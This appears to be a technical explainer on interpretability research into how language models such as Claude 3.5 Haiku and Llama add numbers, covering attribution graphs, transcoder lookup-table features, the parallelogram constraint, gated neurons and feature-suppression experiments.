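Near the end of the model, the features for the last digit and those for the size jointly activate "sum = _95" and raise the score of the token "95". An illustration with invented numbers shows how they can combine. Suppose that the size features give 5 points to 92 and half a point less for each step away from it, down to zero, and that the last-digit features give 3 points to every number ending in 5:

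| Candidate answer | 85 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for size | 1.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Points for last digit | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6.5 | 3 |

The size features alone would give 92 the highest score, and the last-digit features alone would give 85, 95 and 105 equal scores. Added together, they give 95 the highest score. This result also depends on their relative weights. If the last digit added only 1 point, 95 would score 4.5, which is lower than the score for 92.

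### How accurate the estimate has to be

Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If $s$ is the true sum and $E$ the estimate, and the model picks the number with the right last digit that lies closest to $E$, it gets the answer right when

$$|E - s| < 5$$

An estimate of 92 is accurate enough to give 95, because it is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. An estimate of 89 would give 85.

The tens digits alone can't provide this accuracy. A number in the thirties plus a number in the fifties can make anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. For example, 31 + 54 = 85 has the same tens digits as 36 + 59, and its answer has the same last digit. The size features must therefore depend partly on the units digits, and this dependence also determines whether there is a carry. If they located each operand to within 2, the estimate would be off by at most 4.

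Not all the size features need to be that narrow. A range 50 wide gives little information by itself, but several wide ranges with different centres can overlap in a much narrower one, as the range rules did in the bag-of-heuristics account.

The limit of 5 also depends partly on the assumption that the estimate may be too high or too low. If the estimate were never too high and at most 9 too low, the model could always find the correct sum by taking the first number at or above the estimate with the right last digit. The rough information only needs to narrow the sum to at most ten consecutive numbers, because any ten consecutive numbers contain each last digit exactly once.

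The other assumption is that the last digit is the only exact information. If the model had the remainder modulo some larger number $m$, the candidates would be $m$ apart and the estimate could be off by any amount less than $m/2$. Haiku has some features for remainders modulo 50, which would allow an error of almost 25. The "sum = _95" features would allow an error of almost 50, but they can't relax the requirement because their activation depends on the size estimate.

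### What happened when the researchers suppressed features

To test whether the original model handles size and last digit separately, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time and measured the effects on the other groups and on the answer. They set the features to a negative multiple of their normal value (−1 in their text, −2 in the figure caption) and held the attention patterns fixed.

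Suppressing the last-digit features of either operand suppressed "_6 + _9", "sum = _5" and "sum = _95". The size features, including "sum ~92", mostly did not change. Suppressing the size features "~30" and "~59" weakened the rough lookup-table features and "sum ~92" but did not affect the last-digit features.

When the researchers suppressed "_6", the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as one would expect if the two digits come from separate features. The method did not guarantee that the tens digit would stay the same, so this result is stronger evidence than the drop in "_6 + _9", which was almost bound to happen with attention fixed.

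There is less evidence in the other direction, because Ameisen and colleagues describe how suppressing the size features affected other features but not what the model then answered. An answer of 85 or 105, which correctly ends in 5 but is otherwise wrong, would be the counterpart to 98.

The answer of 98 also suggests that "sum ~92" doesn't mean exactly 92. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 8 is 88, which would score 6 points in the invented scoring above, while 98 would score 5. For a nearest-number rule to give 98, the estimate has to be above 93. Either the range around 92 is broad and lopsided, or other size features pull the estimate upwards. The researchers attribute the surviving tens digit to "other magnitude signals" and not to this one group.

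The new last digit is harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the 9 to itself once the 6 was suppressed. By that rule, suppressing "_9" should give 6 + 6 = 12 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. They conclude that this kind of numerology should be taken with "a grain of salt".

The 91 is still consistent with the claim about separate pathways, because the tens digit was again unchanged. It is also consistent with the estimate needed to produce 98, since any value from just above 93 to just below 96 is closer to 91 than to 101. But it is unclear how the model arrives at a last digit when one of its inputs is missing. Pushing a feature to a negative value, unlike deleting it, moves the residual stream in the opposite direction, which may affect later layers like weak evidence for some other digit. Different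 lookup-table features, such as "_9 + _9", could then become active. An attribution graph contains only the features that were active on the original prompt, so it can't show which new ones would become active.

The distance between the operand features and the answer may add to the difficulty. In more general tests, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in a local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the two models had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph is therefore more reliable for showing which features affect which than for predicting the exact final number.

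They also suppressed features further along the path. Suppressing "_6 + _9" made the model spread its predictions over a range of about 5 instead of settling on one answer. This is roughly the range expected if the model still has the size features but lacks the last digit. It suggests that the size features are accurate enough for their task, because a range that narrow contains at most one number with any given last digit. The result isn't a clean measurement of their accuracy, though, because suppression with strong negative values also pushes the model away from numbers ending in 5.

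Suppressing "sum = _95" spread the predictions over a wider band, which Ameisen and colleagues think may come from the "sum ~92" features. This is a little surprising, because the intervention did not target the "sum = _5" features. If those features had a strong direct effect on the output, the predictions should have clustered on numbers ending in 5, such as 85 and 105. A smooth band would mean that the last digit influences the answer mainly through "sum = _95".

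All of these results come from one problem. They are good evidence that Haiku represents the last digit and the size of 36 + 59 in separable form, but weaker evidence that the groups in the diagram are the right units for describing how it does so.

### The connections behind all 10,000 problems

To see whether other sums use the same steps, Ameisen and colleagues turned from the graph of one prompt to the fixed weights between features. The virtual weight from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the dot product of everything $s$ writes before $t$ reads with the direction that $t$ reads:

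$$V_{s \to t} = \left(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right) \cdot W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. The virtual weight is the fixed part of an edge between two features at the same position. It leaves out attention, so virtual weights can describe how features at "=" affect one another, but not how information from "36" and "59" reaches "=".

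Many virtual weights are interference between features that are never active together. For example, a feature that predicts the names of games has some of its strongest connections with features for calendar dates, peptides and Base64-encoded text.

Looking only at large weights doesn't solve the problem. The researchers sampled 1,000 features from their addition graphs for the 18-layer model and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token. Some of those pairs may be active together in other text, but probably not all of them.

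One remedy is to take account of how often features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use the quantity

$$V_{s \to t}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting mostly those tokens on which the target is strongly active. If the two are never active together, it is zero and the connection disappears. The game feature's strongest connections then included features for billiards, sudoku and bingo.

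This correction can rank a tiny virtual weight near the top of the list simply because the two features are often active together. It also makes inhibition hard to detect. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so the formula discards an important connection.

For addition, a simpler remedy is to keep only the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems. This removes the features for peptides and calendar dates, and the rest can be checked against operand plots. Most of the remaining connections made sense given what the features they link respond to.

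Some interference may survive the filter, since two features, such as one for 6 + 9 and one for 1 + 1, can each be active on addition problems without ever being active on the same one. The filter also removes any feature that responds to fewer than ten problems. If Haiku had memorized 36 + 59 = 95 as a separate fact, the feature for it would not appear in this analysis, so the global circuit is compatible with Haiku storing some sums individually.

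Around the features for 36 + 59, the virtual weights show the following connections:

- The "add _9" features feed "_6 + _9", but also "_9 + _9", "_0 + _9" and other lookup-table features involving a 9.
- The "_6 + _9" features feed "sum = _95", but also "sum = _15", "sum = _25" and others ending in 5.
- The "sum = _5" features receive input from "_6 + _9", but also from "_4 + _1", "_8 + _7" and other pairs with the same result.
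- The "~36 + ~60" features receive input from "add ~62" as well as from "add ~57".

For example, on 46 + 19 = 65, "_6 + _9" would contribute to "sum = _65", presumably with help from features for sums near 65. Each entry in the table of last digits therefore applies to a hundred problems, or two hundred if the order of the operands doesn't matter. This is much stronger evidence of a general method than the graph for one prompt, but it concerns the replacement model's weights, and the interventions described above test only one sum.

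Ameisen and colleagues call this structure a "graph of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues had found rules about operands and rules about results, but didn't explain how a unit at "=" could detect a property of the sum from two separate operands. The lookup-table features account for this step. The connections also put the rules in order, from single operands to pairs, then to properties of the sum, and finally to an answer based on several of those properties.

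They still prefer the term "heuristics" because almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. That is true of the individual features, but a complete set of such rules could still amount to an algorithm over the range it covers, as with the neuron heuristics.

### The same circuit in a smaller model

The 18-layer research model has the same families of addition features, but they are less precise, so Ameisen and colleagues used Haiku for their main diagram. The smaller model also depends more on the form of the prompt, and does much better when the problem begins with "calc:". Haiku doesn't need this prefix, but the researchers kept it so that they could compare the two models.

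For the 18-layer model, the researchers published an interactive map of the virtual weights among 2,931 features that are prominent on two-digit addition. A tidy version of the circuit would need far fewer. It would have 210 features for the 100 ordered pairs of last digits, the 10 possible last digits of the sum and the 100 possible remainders modulo 100, plus some add features and a set of rough ranges. The diagram of 36 + 59 therefore compresses a lot of detail. The researchers often found several features with similar roles in one graph, and many of the remaining features have irregular plots that fit none of the main types.

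On these addition problems, the 18-layer model's most likely answer is correct 98.6% of the time, compared with 100% for Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the 18-layer model may make more mistakes because its features are less precise. Examining its wrong answers would help to test this. If the size estimate is too rough, most wrong answers should be out by exactly 10, with the correct last digit. If the lookup-table features confuse neighbouring digits, the last digit should be wrong.

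## Why the sparse features form lookup tables

Ameisen and colleagues attribute lookup-table features such as "_6 + _9" to the architecture of both the language model and the transcoder. Their argument holds up well for the transcoder, but whether it holds for the language model depends on the type of MLP. Most recent open models have gated MLPs, in which a single neuron can detect a property of the sum without a lookup table.

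### The parallelogram constraint

Suppose that attention has added two vectors to the residual stream at "=", one that depends only on $a$ and one that depends only on $b$. A feature's encoder takes a dot product with the residual stream, so each vector contributes separately to the pre-activation:

$$h(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c$$

Here $p(a)$ could be 1 if $a$ ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, or it could grow in proportion to $a$. The constant $c$ includes everything that is the same for all problems, such as the embedding of "=" and the encoder's bias, if the transcoder has one.

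The feature fires when $h$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Now take two problems, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and exchange their second operands. The total pre-activation stays the same, because the same four terms appear on both sides:

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = p(x)+q(y)+p(z)+q(w)+2c = h(x,w) + h(z,y)$$

$$h(x,y) > \theta \ \text{ and } \ h(z,w) > \theta \quad\Rightarrow\quad h(x,w) + h(z,y) > 2\theta$$

If two numbers add up to more than $2\theta$, at least one of them is greater than $\theta$, so a feature that fires on $x+y$ and $z+w$ must also fire on $x+w$ or $z+y$. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint because the residual streams for the four problems are the corners of a parallelogram.

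A feature for "sum = 5" would have to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so it would also fire on at least one of 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. No choice of encoder avoids this, so no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly from the two operands.

### What a feature can detect in one step

Several other conditions do fit the form $p(a)+q(b)+c$, including those of the add and lookup-table features in Haiku's graph. In the table, $c$ is zero.

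| Feature | $p(a)$ | $q(b)$ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| add _9 | 0 | 1 if $b$ ends in 9 | 0.5 |
| Either operand ends in 9 | 1 if $a$ ends in 9 | 1 if $b$ ends in 9 | 0.5 |
| _6 + _9 | 1 if $a$ ends in 6 | 1 if $b$ ends in 9 | 1.5 |
| Sum is at least 100 | $a$ | $b$ | 99.5 |

The constraint allows some properties of the sum, as the last row shows. A feature can detect in one step that a sum is above some limit, but not that it lies between two limits. For example, a feature for sums from 90 to 100 would have to fire on 40 + 55 and 50 + 45, which both equal 95, but not on the problems made by exchanging their second operands, 40 + 45 = 85 and 50 + 55 = 105. In an operand plot, the constraint therefore allows stripes along either axis, grids of points, patches, and everything on one side of a diagonal, but not a narrow diagonal stripe.

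The constraint also determines how large an exact table has to be. Suppose a feature should fire only when the sum ends in 5. If it fired on both "_6 + _9" and "_7 + _8", it would also have to fire on "_6 + _8" or "_7 + _9", which end in 4 and 6. The same happens with any two of the ten pairs whose sum ends in 5, so a feature that is never wrong can cover only one pair. An exact table for all ten last digits would therefore need 100 entries, one for each ordered pair of digits.

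However, exact features aren't the only possible intermediate step. For single-digit operands, a later feature could detect "sum = 5" from just two earlier ones:

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b-4) - 3\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-5)$$

This expression is 0 for sums up to 4, 1 for a sum of 5, and negative for larger sums. Both earlier features satisfy the constraint, since each rises with $a+b$ above some threshold. Neither is an entry in a lookup table, which would need six features for the same sum, from "0 + 5" to "5 + 0".

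The constraint requires only some intermediate step, and transcoders probably use a lookup table for it because of the sparsity penalty. Of the 100 pairs of single digits, 85 have a sum of at least 5, so the feature $\text{ReLU}(a+b-4)$ would be active on 85 pairs, while a table entry is active on one. The penalty applies to active features, not to the number of features in the dictionary, so training favours many narrow features over a few broad ones.

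### When the operands' contributions are separate

The proof assumes that $a$ and $b$ contribute to the feature separately, which is no longer true once an earlier layer has combined them. For example, a "sum = _5" feature can fire on all ten pairs because it takes the lookup-table features as input. The constraint therefore applies to features in the layer where the operands are first combined, but not necessarily to later ones.

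Attention can also combine the operands. A head's attention weights add up to 1 across positions, so if one head attends to both operands, changing $b$ can alter how much it copies from $a$. Information from the first operand can also reach the second operand's position, where an MLP could combine the two before anything reaches "=". Nikankin and colleagues found that separate heads copy the two operands in Llama 3 8B, so the assumption is reasonable for that model.

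The model's normalization divides the residual stream by a positive number that depends on both operands. If the feature has no bias and a threshold of zero, this division doesn't affect whether the feature fires, because it doesn't change the sign. With a positive threshold, the constraint can fail, but only to the extent that the divisor varies between problems. Operand plots combine 10,000 problems, each with its own attention pattern and divisor, so they need not satisfy the constraint exactly.

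### A gated neuron that detects parity

Ameisen and colleagues apply the constraint to the model's neurons as well, on the grounds that a neuron applies a nonlinearity to the sum of its inputs. That describes a neuron in a plain MLP. A gated neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream, $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, where

$$\text{SiLU}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

is the nonlinearity in the Llama and Qwen models. Each reading on its own has the form $p(a)+q(b)+c$, but their product doesn't.

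Parity, meaning whether a number is even or odd, gives the simplest example. Let the gate $g$ read +1 when $a$ is even and −1 when $a$ is odd, and let $u$ do the same for $b$. SiLU turns +1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, so the neuron's activation is:

| | $b$ even | $b$ odd |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ even | +0.73 | −0.73 |
| $a$ odd | −0.27 | +0.27 |

A single neuron detects the parity of the sum in one step because its activation is positive when the sum is even and negative when it is odd. The activation is positive for 2 + 4 and 3 + 5 but negative for 2 + 5 and 3 + 4, which violates the parallelogram constraint.

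A single transcoder feature can't imitate this neuron because it would have to be more active for both kinds of even sum than for either kind of odd sum, which the constraint rules out. Two features, "even + even" and "odd + odd", are enough. They can reproduce the four values exactly if the "even + even" feature also fires, more weakly, when only $b$ is even, and the output has a constant of −0.73. The transcoder then has two entries of a lookup table where the model has one neuron.

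This example is derived from the formula for a gated neuron, not observed in a trained model. Parity does matter in real models, though. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B computes sums with features that repeat at intervals such as 2, 5 and 10. A feature that repeats every 2 numbers distinguishes even from odd. Baeumel and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3 8B that detects even results. But an operand plot can't show whether such a neuron computes parity itself or reads it from earlier neurons.

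### Whether real gates allow this

The two even cases give unequal activations, 0.73 and 0.27, because the nonlinearity applies to only one of the readings. Breslow (2026), in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention*, describes this as a broken symmetry. Swapping the readings, or doubling one and halving the other, would not change a plain product $g\,u$, but it can change the activation when SiLU is applied to the gate.

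The size of the gate reading therefore matters. If the gate reading is $\pm k$, the activation for "odd + odd" is $e^{-k}$ times the activation for "even + even", which is 37% for $k=1$ and 0.7% for $k=5$. At $k=5$, the sign is still correct, but the neuron hardly responds when $a$ is odd. With gate readings of ±0.1 and other readings of ±10, the two activations would be nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48.

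Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 4B, negative gate readings are uncommon in most neurons, and strong activations of either sign occur when the gate is positive. This counts against the parity neuron as described above, which needs a negative gate to recognize "odd + odd".

But a gated neuron can escape the constraint without relying on a negative gate. When the gate is strongly negative, SiLU is close to zero, so the neuron has a large positive activation only if both readings are positive. It can therefore combine two conditions on the sum. Suppose that

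$$g = a+b-89.5, \qquad u = 100.5-(a+b)$$

Each reading detects only that the sum is above or below some limit. Their product detects a range:

| Problem | Gate $g$ | Other reading $u$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 45 = 85 | −4.5 | 15.5 | −0.8 |
| 40 + 55 = 95 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 50 + 45 = 95 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 50 + 55 = 105 | 15.5 | −4.5 | −70 |

The neuron's activation is positive only for sums from 90 to 100. On an operand plot, these positive values would form the narrow diagonal stripe that no transcoder feature can produce in one step. The activation is also strongly negative for larger sums, and Shabalin and Piotrowski would count this second signal as a separate unit.

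The parity neuron can work in a similar way. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the parities of the operands, with +1 for even and −1 for odd. If the neuron's two readings are $g = 1+s_b-s_a$ and $u = 1+s_a-s_b$, it outputs 0.73 when the sum is even, because both readings are then +1, and a negative value when the sum is odd. These constructions show what gated neurons can compute, but not that training produces neurons with these weights.

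### Whether the table belongs to the model

If a gated model has neurons like these, its transcoder has to describe them with units that can't compute the same function. It could reproduce a neuron that fires for sums from 90 to 100 with patches such as "~40 + ~50", spaced along the diagonal. A later transcoder feature could combine those patches and fire for the whole range. The attribution graph would show two steps, a lookup table followed by a sum feature, although the model took only one. The transcoder would then not be mechanistically faithful, even if its output were accurate.

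The interventions on Haiku don't rule this out. They show that the direction written by the "_6 + _9" feature affects later layers, but any unit or combination of units in the original MLP could have written it.

Ameisen and colleagues don't say whether Haiku's MLPs are gated, but their description of its neurons fits a plain MLP. If the MLPs are plain, the constraint would apply to the model too, and Haiku would need some intermediate step at the layer where the operands meet. That step still wouldn't have to be a lookup table, because the language model's training doesn't penalize active neurons as transcoder training does. Broad, overlapping neurons like those in the two-feature example for "sum = 5" would be just as acceptable.

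For an open model, researchers could compare operand plots of neurons and transcoder features at the layer where the model first combines the operands. If the neuron plots show diagonal stripes and the feature plots show points or patches, the lookup table comes from the transcoder. If both show points, the model itself has something like a lookup table. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the transcoder features that matter for addition in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B match single neurons, which is some evidence that not every transcoder feature is an artefact.

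### Replacement layers with other units

Researchers could also change the replacement layer so that its units are no longer subject to the constraint. Adding a linear map to a transcoder isn't enough. A skip transcoder does this, computing

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b$$

where $a$ is the vector of feature activations. If the input $x$ is a part from one operand plus a part from the other, $W_{\text{skip}}x$ is as well. The extra term can pass on information about each operand, but it can't detect that one ends in 6 while the other ends in 9. The features still have to do that, under the same constraint.

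Units that multiply would remove the problem. A bilinear layer computes $(W_1x)\odot(W_2x)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. It is a gated MLP without the nonlinearity, so the parity unit would give exactly +1 for even sums and −1 for odd ones. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) considers using such layers in the language model itself. Citing earlier experiments, it describes them as at least as good per parameter as plain MLPs and only slightly worse than the best gated ones. A bilinear transcoder could instead be trained for an existing model and tested directly on addition.

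Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, propose a replacement layer (MOLT) whose units are whole linear maps. They give addition as one reason for it. In their view, the lookup-table description is "accurate in some sense" but inefficient, and it misses structure in how the model represents numbers. Their layer computes

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

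The factor with $\phi$ determines whether and how strongly transform $t$ is active, and the matrix $U_tV_t$ determines what it does to the residual stream. Because the two parts multiply, a transform can be active when $a$ has some property and then act on the information about $b$.

For last digits, this could replace 100 table entries with 10 transforms. The transform for "$a$ ends in 6" would turn the representation of 9 into that of 5, the representation of 8 into that of 4, and so on. One linear map can do this if, for example, the ten digits have linearly independent vectors. This example illustrates what the architecture permits, but Lindsey and colleagues do not report such a circuit.

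Researchers trained MOLTs on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using matrices with ranks from 32 to 512. The rank limits how many independent directions a transform can write to. With the same number of active units, the smallest MOLTs reconstructed the MLP's output better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared the layers' Jacobians in the 18-layer model. A Jacobian is the matrix that describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly, so comparing Jacobians tests whether the replacement responds to its input as the original does. MOLTs matched the original MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and the transcoders' match worsened as they grew. One reason MOLTs match better is that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features,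 whereas each active transform in a MOLT can contribute many directions.

These measurements are evidence that transcoders miss part of how an MLP works, but they don't test addition separately, so we don't know whether a MOLT would find ten transforms for the last digit, a hundred, or something harder to describe. A transform is also harder to interpret than a feature because it has no fixed output direction to examine. Lindsey and colleagues found it fairly easy to describe when a transform is active, but harder to describe what it does. In some graphs, the transform only repeated what the features already showed, as when a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

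*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield et al., 2025) introduces a similar layer, the Mixture of Decoders, which also uses a few whole linear maps at a time but doesn't restrict their rank. The maps share most of their parameters to keep the total number manageable. Each column of a map is a vector common to all maps, multiplied entry by entry with a vector specific to that map. Lindsey and colleagues suspect their own low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, but say this needs further comparison.

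## The same features in ordinary text, nested expressions and other operations

All 10,000 problems behind the operand plots have the form "calc: a+b=", so a feature that looks like an entry in an addition table on those prompts might only be responding to that format. To check this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at other text that activates Claude 3.5 Haiku's "_6 + _9" feature. The feature was also active in tables and citations that contain no written addition problem, often where adding a 6 and a 9 gave a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

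They don't report how often the feature is active without such a reason. They also chose their examples from their successes, and estimate that attribution graphs give them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Tables and citations

One example is a table of astronomical measurements, each with a start and an end time. The feature is most active just before the minute at which one measurement ends. The model has to infer that measurement's duration from earlier rows, which lasted 38 to 39 minutes. One of them, for example, runs from 19:36.51 to 20:15.25, or 38.74 minutes. The measurement starts at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ends at minute 45.

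Another example is a business table with costs of $17,940, $26,880 and $35,820. Lindsey and colleagues describe the last step as an increase of $8,970, but it is actually $8,940. With either increase, the sum in thousands is roughly 26 + 9 = 35, which is probably why the feature is active. If so, the 9 comes from rounding, and the feature can be active without a written number that ends in 9.

The example they studied most closely is a citation of the journal *Polymer*, "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the volume and 837 the page. The journal was founded in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so

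$$\text{year} = (\text{founding year} - 1) + \text{volume} = 1959 + 36 = 1995$$

The prompt stops after the first digit of the year, and Haiku completes it with "995". In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues recognized five kinds of feature from the plain addition problems: "add ~36", "add _6", "_6 + _9", "~36 + ~60" and "sum = _95". The other operand comes from features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The simplified graph has no step that subtracts one from the founding year. Apparently, the model uses the "founded in a year ending in 0" feature where an ordinary sum would use "_9".

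To test whether the lookup-table feature matters here, the researchers first suppressed it, setting it to −2 times its normal value. In a second test they set it to −1 times its value and activated "_9 + _9" instead. The table gives the probabilities of the six likeliest completions in each case, in percent:

| Completion | No change | "_6 + _9" suppressed | "_9 + _9" in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
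| 992 | | 2.3 | |
| 993 | 0.1 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| 994 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 995 | 98.6 | | 18.2 |
| 996 | 0.1 | | 0.7 |
| 997 | 0.1 | 54.8 | 7.2 |
| 998 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 66.6 |
| 999 | | 1.8 | |

Suppression removed 995 from the most likely answers, but the model still predicted years in the 1990s. Odd numbers still received most of the probability, so the model may have retained some information that the sum was odd. The replacement changed the prediction to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18.

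The replacement is a better test than the suppressions on "calc: 36+59=" because the researchers could predict the new last digit from the table entry they put in, whereas they had to explain the suppression results after the fact. Lindsey and colleagues also found that suppressing "_6 + _9" had only a weak direct effect on the output, and that most of its influence passed through the sum features. This makes it less likely that "_9 + _9" simply raises the score of every number ending in 8, with no addition involved.

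This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to the "calc:" format, but limited evidence of a general adder, because the researchers intervened on only one citation, and its last two digits happen to come from the same sum, 36 + 59 = 95. They report no interventions on the two tables. Feucht and colleagues describe similar reuse in Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses its addition of numbers for months and weekdays.

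Lindsey and colleagues leave open how Haiku recognizes that a text calls for addition and how it finds the numbers to add. In the citation, it has to ignore the page number, 837, and recall a founding year that the text doesn't mention. Besides a table of sums that works in many contexts, an adder needs a way to select the operands. Attention probably does some of this selection, but an attribution graph treats attention patterns as fixed.

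### Intermediate results

In the citation, the sum is also the answer. In a longer calculation, the model has to use an intermediate sum without giving it as the answer, even though features such as "4 + 5" directly raise the score of "9". Lindsey and colleagues examined this with the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku correctly completes with 27.

The graph contains a lookup-table feature for 4 + 5 and another for 3 × 9. Features for "multiply by 3" and "multiple of 9" also contribute to the answer. Another group of features responds to expressions in which a sum is then multiplied. This group helps activate both lookup-table features, and it activates a feature that seems to represent 9 as an intermediate result.

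The "4 + 5" features therefore push the model towards the answer "9" and also supply the 9 used in the multiplication. The expression-type features favour the second effect.

It is less clear what stops the model from answering "9". The intermediate-step feature only slightly lowers that token's score. The strongest negative inputs to "9" come from error nodes, which represent the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues say they don't know whether the suppression they can see matters in the original model. They report no interventions on this prompt, so the account is still a hypothesis.

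When a model writes out its steps, it also has to do the operations in the right order. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) studied such steps in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using per-layer transcoders. On (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early, giving 98, and added 7 to reach 105. The researchers traced the mistake to a very active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added first, 14 + 7 = 21, and reached the correct answer, 147.

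Both multiplications were correct, and only the order was wrong. A last-layer feature can affect only the choice of the next token, because no later layer uses its output. The intervention therefore probably made the model write "Add" instead of "Multiply", and the rest of the corrected answer followed from that word. Zhao and colleagues corrected another error by amplifying a feature, but they call the method a proof of concept, not a general solution. They also analysed the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so the original Llama may make this mistake for a different reason.

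Their main experiment used the graphs to detect wrong steps. They reduced each graph to summary statistics, such as the number of active features, and trained a classifier on them. Given one wrong and one correct step from synthetic arithmetic problems, the classifier would rate the wrong one as more suspicious about 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that didn't use graphs. On word problems in ordinary language, the classifier trained on arithmetic would do so only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

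That drop is only weak evidence that Llama calculates differently in word problems. The statistics don't identify which features are active, and a wrong step may come from misreading the question.

### The model's explanation of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word. After it answered 95, they asked how it got there. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same operand, lookup-table and sum features as before, so the new wording of the question doesn't account for the difference between the graph and Haiku's explanation.

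Haiku's explanation is partly right, because the graph also includes a step for 6 + 9. But that step gives only the last digit, and nothing in the graph carries a one.

The graph is incomplete, however, so not finding a carrying step is weaker evidence than finding one would be. Replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" in the citation doesn't show whether the model carries, because 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a one and the tens digit would have stayed the same under either method. The experiment on "calc: 36+59=" is more informative. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the last-digit features, the "sum ~92" features mostly kept their activation.

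A cleaner test would substitute an entry without a carry, such as "_1 + _1". The answer should become 82 if the carry depends on this entry, and 92 if it doesn't. Baeumel and colleagues ran a similar test in Llama 3 8B by swapping the activations behind the last digit, and the model mostly produced the new digit without its carry.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two abilities. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which describe the method taught in school. Training taught it to add by adjusting its weights until the answers were right, which did not require the model to be able to describe the method it was using.

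A plausible explanation given after the answer is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached it. But this example covers only one question to one model, and doesn't show that models can never report on their own computations. Steps written before the answer can affect it, because they become part of the model's input. In Llama's nested expression, a different second step led to a different result. Even so, Lindsey and colleagues describe other cases in which a model's written reasoning doesn't match its internal computation.

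### Comparing numbers

Researchers have also applied cross-layer transcoders to comparing numbers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the older model GPT-2 Small should complete with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in this model together lower the scores of years before the given one and raise those of later years.

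Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, selected the influential ones on the 1711 prompt, and measured their effects for about 100 different starting years. Some features contributed little to comparing the years. One promoted large numbers, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14, where it promoted numbers from about 10 to 30. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task.

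The feature for years 6 to 14 resembles a lookup-table entry because it handles one small part of the task. Goodfire suggests that similar features cover other years, but a search that starts from 1711 wouldn't find them. In an August 2025 review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at five organizations, including Anthropic, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, say the narrowness probably results from how training rewards sparse transcoders. The lookup tables for addition may be narrow for the same reason.

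Like "_6 + _9", some of these features are active well beyond the test prompt. One that promotes later years also responds to a date in Roman numerals, and another is active before large prices, percentages and measurements.

### Addition in open-weight models

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models, and users have generated over 7,000 attribution graphs on the public site Neuronpedia, according to the joint review. The replications it describes cover comparison in GPT-2 but not two-operand addition.

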